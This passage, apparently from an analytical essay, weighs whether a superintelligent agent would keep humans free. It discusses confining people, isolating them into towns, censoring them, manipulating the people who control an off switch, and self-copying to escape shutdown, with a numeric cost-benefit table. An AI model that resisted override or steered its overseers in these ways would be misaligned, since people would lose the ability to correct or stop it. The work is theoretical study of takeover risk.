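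In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police arrested many of the country's best engineers and put them to work in prison design offices. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber in one of them, with help from Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme. These prisoners could still judge for themselves whether a wing would hold. In biology, the state told scientists what to believe. In 1948 it made Trofim Lysenko's mistaken rejection of genetics official doctrine. Biologists had to repeat it, though many of them weren't prisoners, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. The engineers had learned their trade before they were arrested, however, so their success tells us little about people who grow up in captivity.

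Captives might also tell the agent what they think it wants to hear. The agent can reward honesty on questions that eventually get an answer. Suppose it rewards each forecast with 1 minus the squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A captive who thinks a comet has a 70% chance of passing safely has an expected reward of 0.79 for saying 70%, but only 0.75 for saying 90% to please the agent. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can settle, such as whether the agent's whole approach to physics is mistaken. Those may be the questions on which it most needs an honest answer, and captives have more reason than free people to give a pleasing one. The agent could reduce the problem by never telling them its own view.

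Simulated people would be less dangerous still, but their independence would depend on how the agent made them. If it built them from its own theory of human nature, they would reproduce the theory's mistakes. If it copied real brains in enough detail, it could get human judgements without understanding how people reach them. It could also reset the copies after each question so that they never picked up its opinions. Nobody can copy a human brain yet. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. If a superintelligence learned to copy human brains, it would lose most of its reason to rely on living people, unless the simulations took more resources to run than people do.

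The agent could also leave only a small number of people free. In the earlier example, where people's typical error is 10 times the agent's and their errors correlate at 0.1, consulting ten thousand people removes about 9% of the agent's error variance, almost exactly as much as consulting eight billion would. The agent would need the rest to be free only if it wanted the rare exceptional minds that a large population produces.

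The agent could do much better by keeping people apart. Suppose it divided ten thousand people into ten towns that never communicated, and that errors still had a correlation of 0.1 within each town but were independent between towns. The ten towns together would remove about half of the agent's error variance, over five times as much as all of humanity would if everyone were connected. This is an extreme case, because people everywhere have similar brains and would share some mistakes even if they never met. But it shows that an agent looking for independent minds could have a reason to stop people from moving between towns or writing to each other, even while letting them think whatever they liked.

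The remaining substitute is people who feel free but aren't. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI assistants that claim only to offer suggestions but run people's lives, from what they eat to whom they date. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make good ones. The AI acts in people's best interests, but they gradually lose the ability to think critically or decide anything for themselves. For an agent that wanted human judgement, this would be the worst substitute, because people would end up with the agent's opinions or none at all.

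A more careful agent would steer people only on subjects that affected its own safety. Human rulers have done something similar. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, argue that many dictators now stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, using propaganda, censorship and favours to the well-informed. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online and concentrated on removing posts that might lead people to act together. A ruler who does this can learn what people are unhappy about while limiting what they can do about it.

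It isn't clear that an agent could separate useful thoughts from dangerous ones so neatly. Someone who can see what it has overlooked may also see how to get past its defences, because it may have overlooked a hole in them. If it steered people away from such ideas, it would lose some of the corrections it needed most. I think this is the best argument for step 4, although the people most likely to help the agent would also be the most likely to defeat it. The argument applies to any agent that doesn't know where its blind spots are.

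### The danger free people pose

People could threaten a superintelligence without outwitting it themselves, by building another one. The agent would know they could do this because they had already done it once. The second superintelligence could have different goals and might be strong enough to take everything the first one had. People might also be able to switch the agent off, at least while they ran its power stations.

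The agent could guard against a rival by controlling computer chips and leaving people's beliefs alone. Nuclear weapons are limited in a similar way, since anyone can study the physics but very few people can get enriched uranium. An agent that owned every large chip factory could let people think and say what they liked about AI. The protection would weaken if people learned to build powerful AI with fewer chips, and people without computers might also have fewer useful ideas. Still, this is probably the form of protection that interferes least with free thought.

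Aaron Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the human power to override an agent reduces what it can expect to achieve, whatever its goal. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interferes. If there is a 5% chance of an override that would lose it 60 units, it expects only 97. Reducing that chance to 1% would raise this to 99.4. The calculation is the same whether the goal is paperclips, theorems or comet defences, so all these agents have some reason to make an override less likely. They could do it by behaving well, making themselves indispensable, influencing people or removing them. Clark says that the choice depends on how much the agent would have to give up for each option.

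Clark thinks even an agent with a good goal would face this temptation. An agent that wanted human welfare wouldn't kill everyone, but it might still make sure nobody ever used the off switch. If 1,000 people controlled the switch in a population of eight billion, the agent could manipulate all of them while directly affecting only one person in eight million. Clark accepts that this reasoning fails if everyone is worse off under a power they can't hold to account, or if the agent's goal rules out manipulating anyone.

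The same plan would suit an agent that cared nothing for welfare but had a use for human thought. It could steer the thousand people who control the switch and leave everyone else alone, which would remove one danger with almost no loss of ideas. It would still have to worry that someone without access to the switch might build a rival AI.

Clark's argument applies only to goals that take time and that the agent has to pursue itself, which seems true of most goals a superintelligence might have. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to these agents, but a superintelligence's makers would have to give it incomplete preferences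 on purpose.

The most important assumption in Clark's argument is that the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden, because it thinks people can't teach it anything about its goal and won't catch its mistakes. But the argument from usefulness depends on whether people can catch its mistakes. Clark acknowledges that an agent sure of its goal could still welcome an override if it expected people to notice errors in how it was pursuing that goal. Clark's conclusion therefore can't show that human judgement is worthless to the agent, since the argument assumes this from the start.

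But the agent could get most of this corrective value from advice, without letting anyone overrule it. Suppose that when the agent and people disagree, the agent is right nine times out of ten, and the right choice is worth 10 units more than the wrong one. If people overrule it every time they disagree, it does 8 units worse per disagreement, on average, than if it ignored them. If it can examine their reasons and tell when they are right, it does 1 unit better on average than if it ignored them. An override is worth more than advice only when the agent would reject good advice, and an agent with that fault may not know it.

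Clark also compares situations in which people supply the same things and differ only in how likely they are to interfere. The argument therefore shows that the agent would prefer the same people to be less inclined to stop it, which gives it a reason to steer them. The argument doesn't show that the agent would be better off without people, so it doesn't support killing them.

Another of Clark's results is somewhat reassuring. The agent can't gain more from preventing overrides than it expects to lose from them, so once an override is unlikely enough, further prevention would use more resources than it could be expected to save. If steering people used one millionth of the agent's resources and worked half the time, it would stop being worthwhile once the expected loss fell below two millionths of those resources. But as the agent got better at steering, it would have a reason to start again.

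### The test with numbers

Freedom is worth g − p − c to the agent, where g is the value that free thought adds, p is the added risk of losing everything, and c is the resources people use. The figures for g and p below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that free thought adds one part in a million to the agent's value and that freedom adds a two-in-a-million chance of losing everything. Turchin estimates that housing everyone in space would take about 2 parts in 100 billion of the Earth's mass, so c is small enough to ignore. The sum is about minus one part in a million, so freedom leaves the agent worse off. Most people would accept a two-in-a-million risk for something they valued, but this agent would be risking everything it will ever have for a gain of one millionth.

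Even if g were greater than p, freedom would also have to beat the substitutes. Suppose that captivity removes the whole risk, uses the same resources and spoils a fraction f of the value of people's thinking. Freedom is then better only if

f > p ÷ g.

With the figures above, p ÷ g is 2, so freedom would be better for the agent only if captivity spoiled more than 200% of the value, which is impossible unless captives actively mislead the agent. If p were a tenth of g, freedom would be better if captivity spoiled more than 10%. So the evidence about slaves and prison engineers matters only when p is smaller than g. When p is greater, the agent is better off going without people's thoughts than freeing the people, however badly they think in captivity.

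A superintelligence could make p very small by keeping copies of itself in several places. If people had a 1% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, their chance of destroying all of them would be one in a million with three copies and one in 10 billion with five. Copies in a few star systems would be enough to put the agent beyond human reach. The exception is again a rival superintelligence, which might be able to attack every copy at once, in which case the chances wouldn't be independent.

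The agent's superiority protects it but also makes people less useful to it. Their help shrinks with the square of the gap in accuracy, so an agent that became 10 times more accurate would get about a hundredth as much from them. Freedom becomes more attractive only if p falls faster than their help does. In the table, g falls a hundredfold and p a thousandfold each time the agent becomes 10 times more capable, while c stays at Turchin's estimate. Figures are in parts per million.

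| Agent's capability | g | p | c | g − p − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 2 | 0.000017 | −1 |
| 10 times higher | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000017 | +0.008 |
| 100 times higher | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 0.000017 | +0.00008 |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.000001 | 0.000000002 | 0.000017 | −0.000016 |

Letting people think freely isn't worthwhile for the agent at first, because people are too dangerous. It then becomes worthwhile for a while, until their ideas are worth less than their habitat. That last change assumes the agent still has only the Earth's resources. If it had all the planets in the Solar System, c would be about 450 times smaller and the last row would be positive too. If p fell only tenfold at each step, the sum would be negative in every row.

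The gains in the middle rows are so small that almost anything else could outweigh them. At 10 times the starting capability, for example, the agent would prefer to leave people free only if captivity spoiled more than a fifth of their thinking. Captivity might well spoil that much, but if the agent had a safe substitute that spoiled only a tenth, such as a good simulation, it would use that instead.

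The order of the rows also matters, because people would have to survive the first stage, when their freedom doesn't benefit the agent, to reach the second. An agent that foresaw every stage in the table might confine people early and release them once they could no longer harm it, provided that confinement hadn't ruined their thinking.
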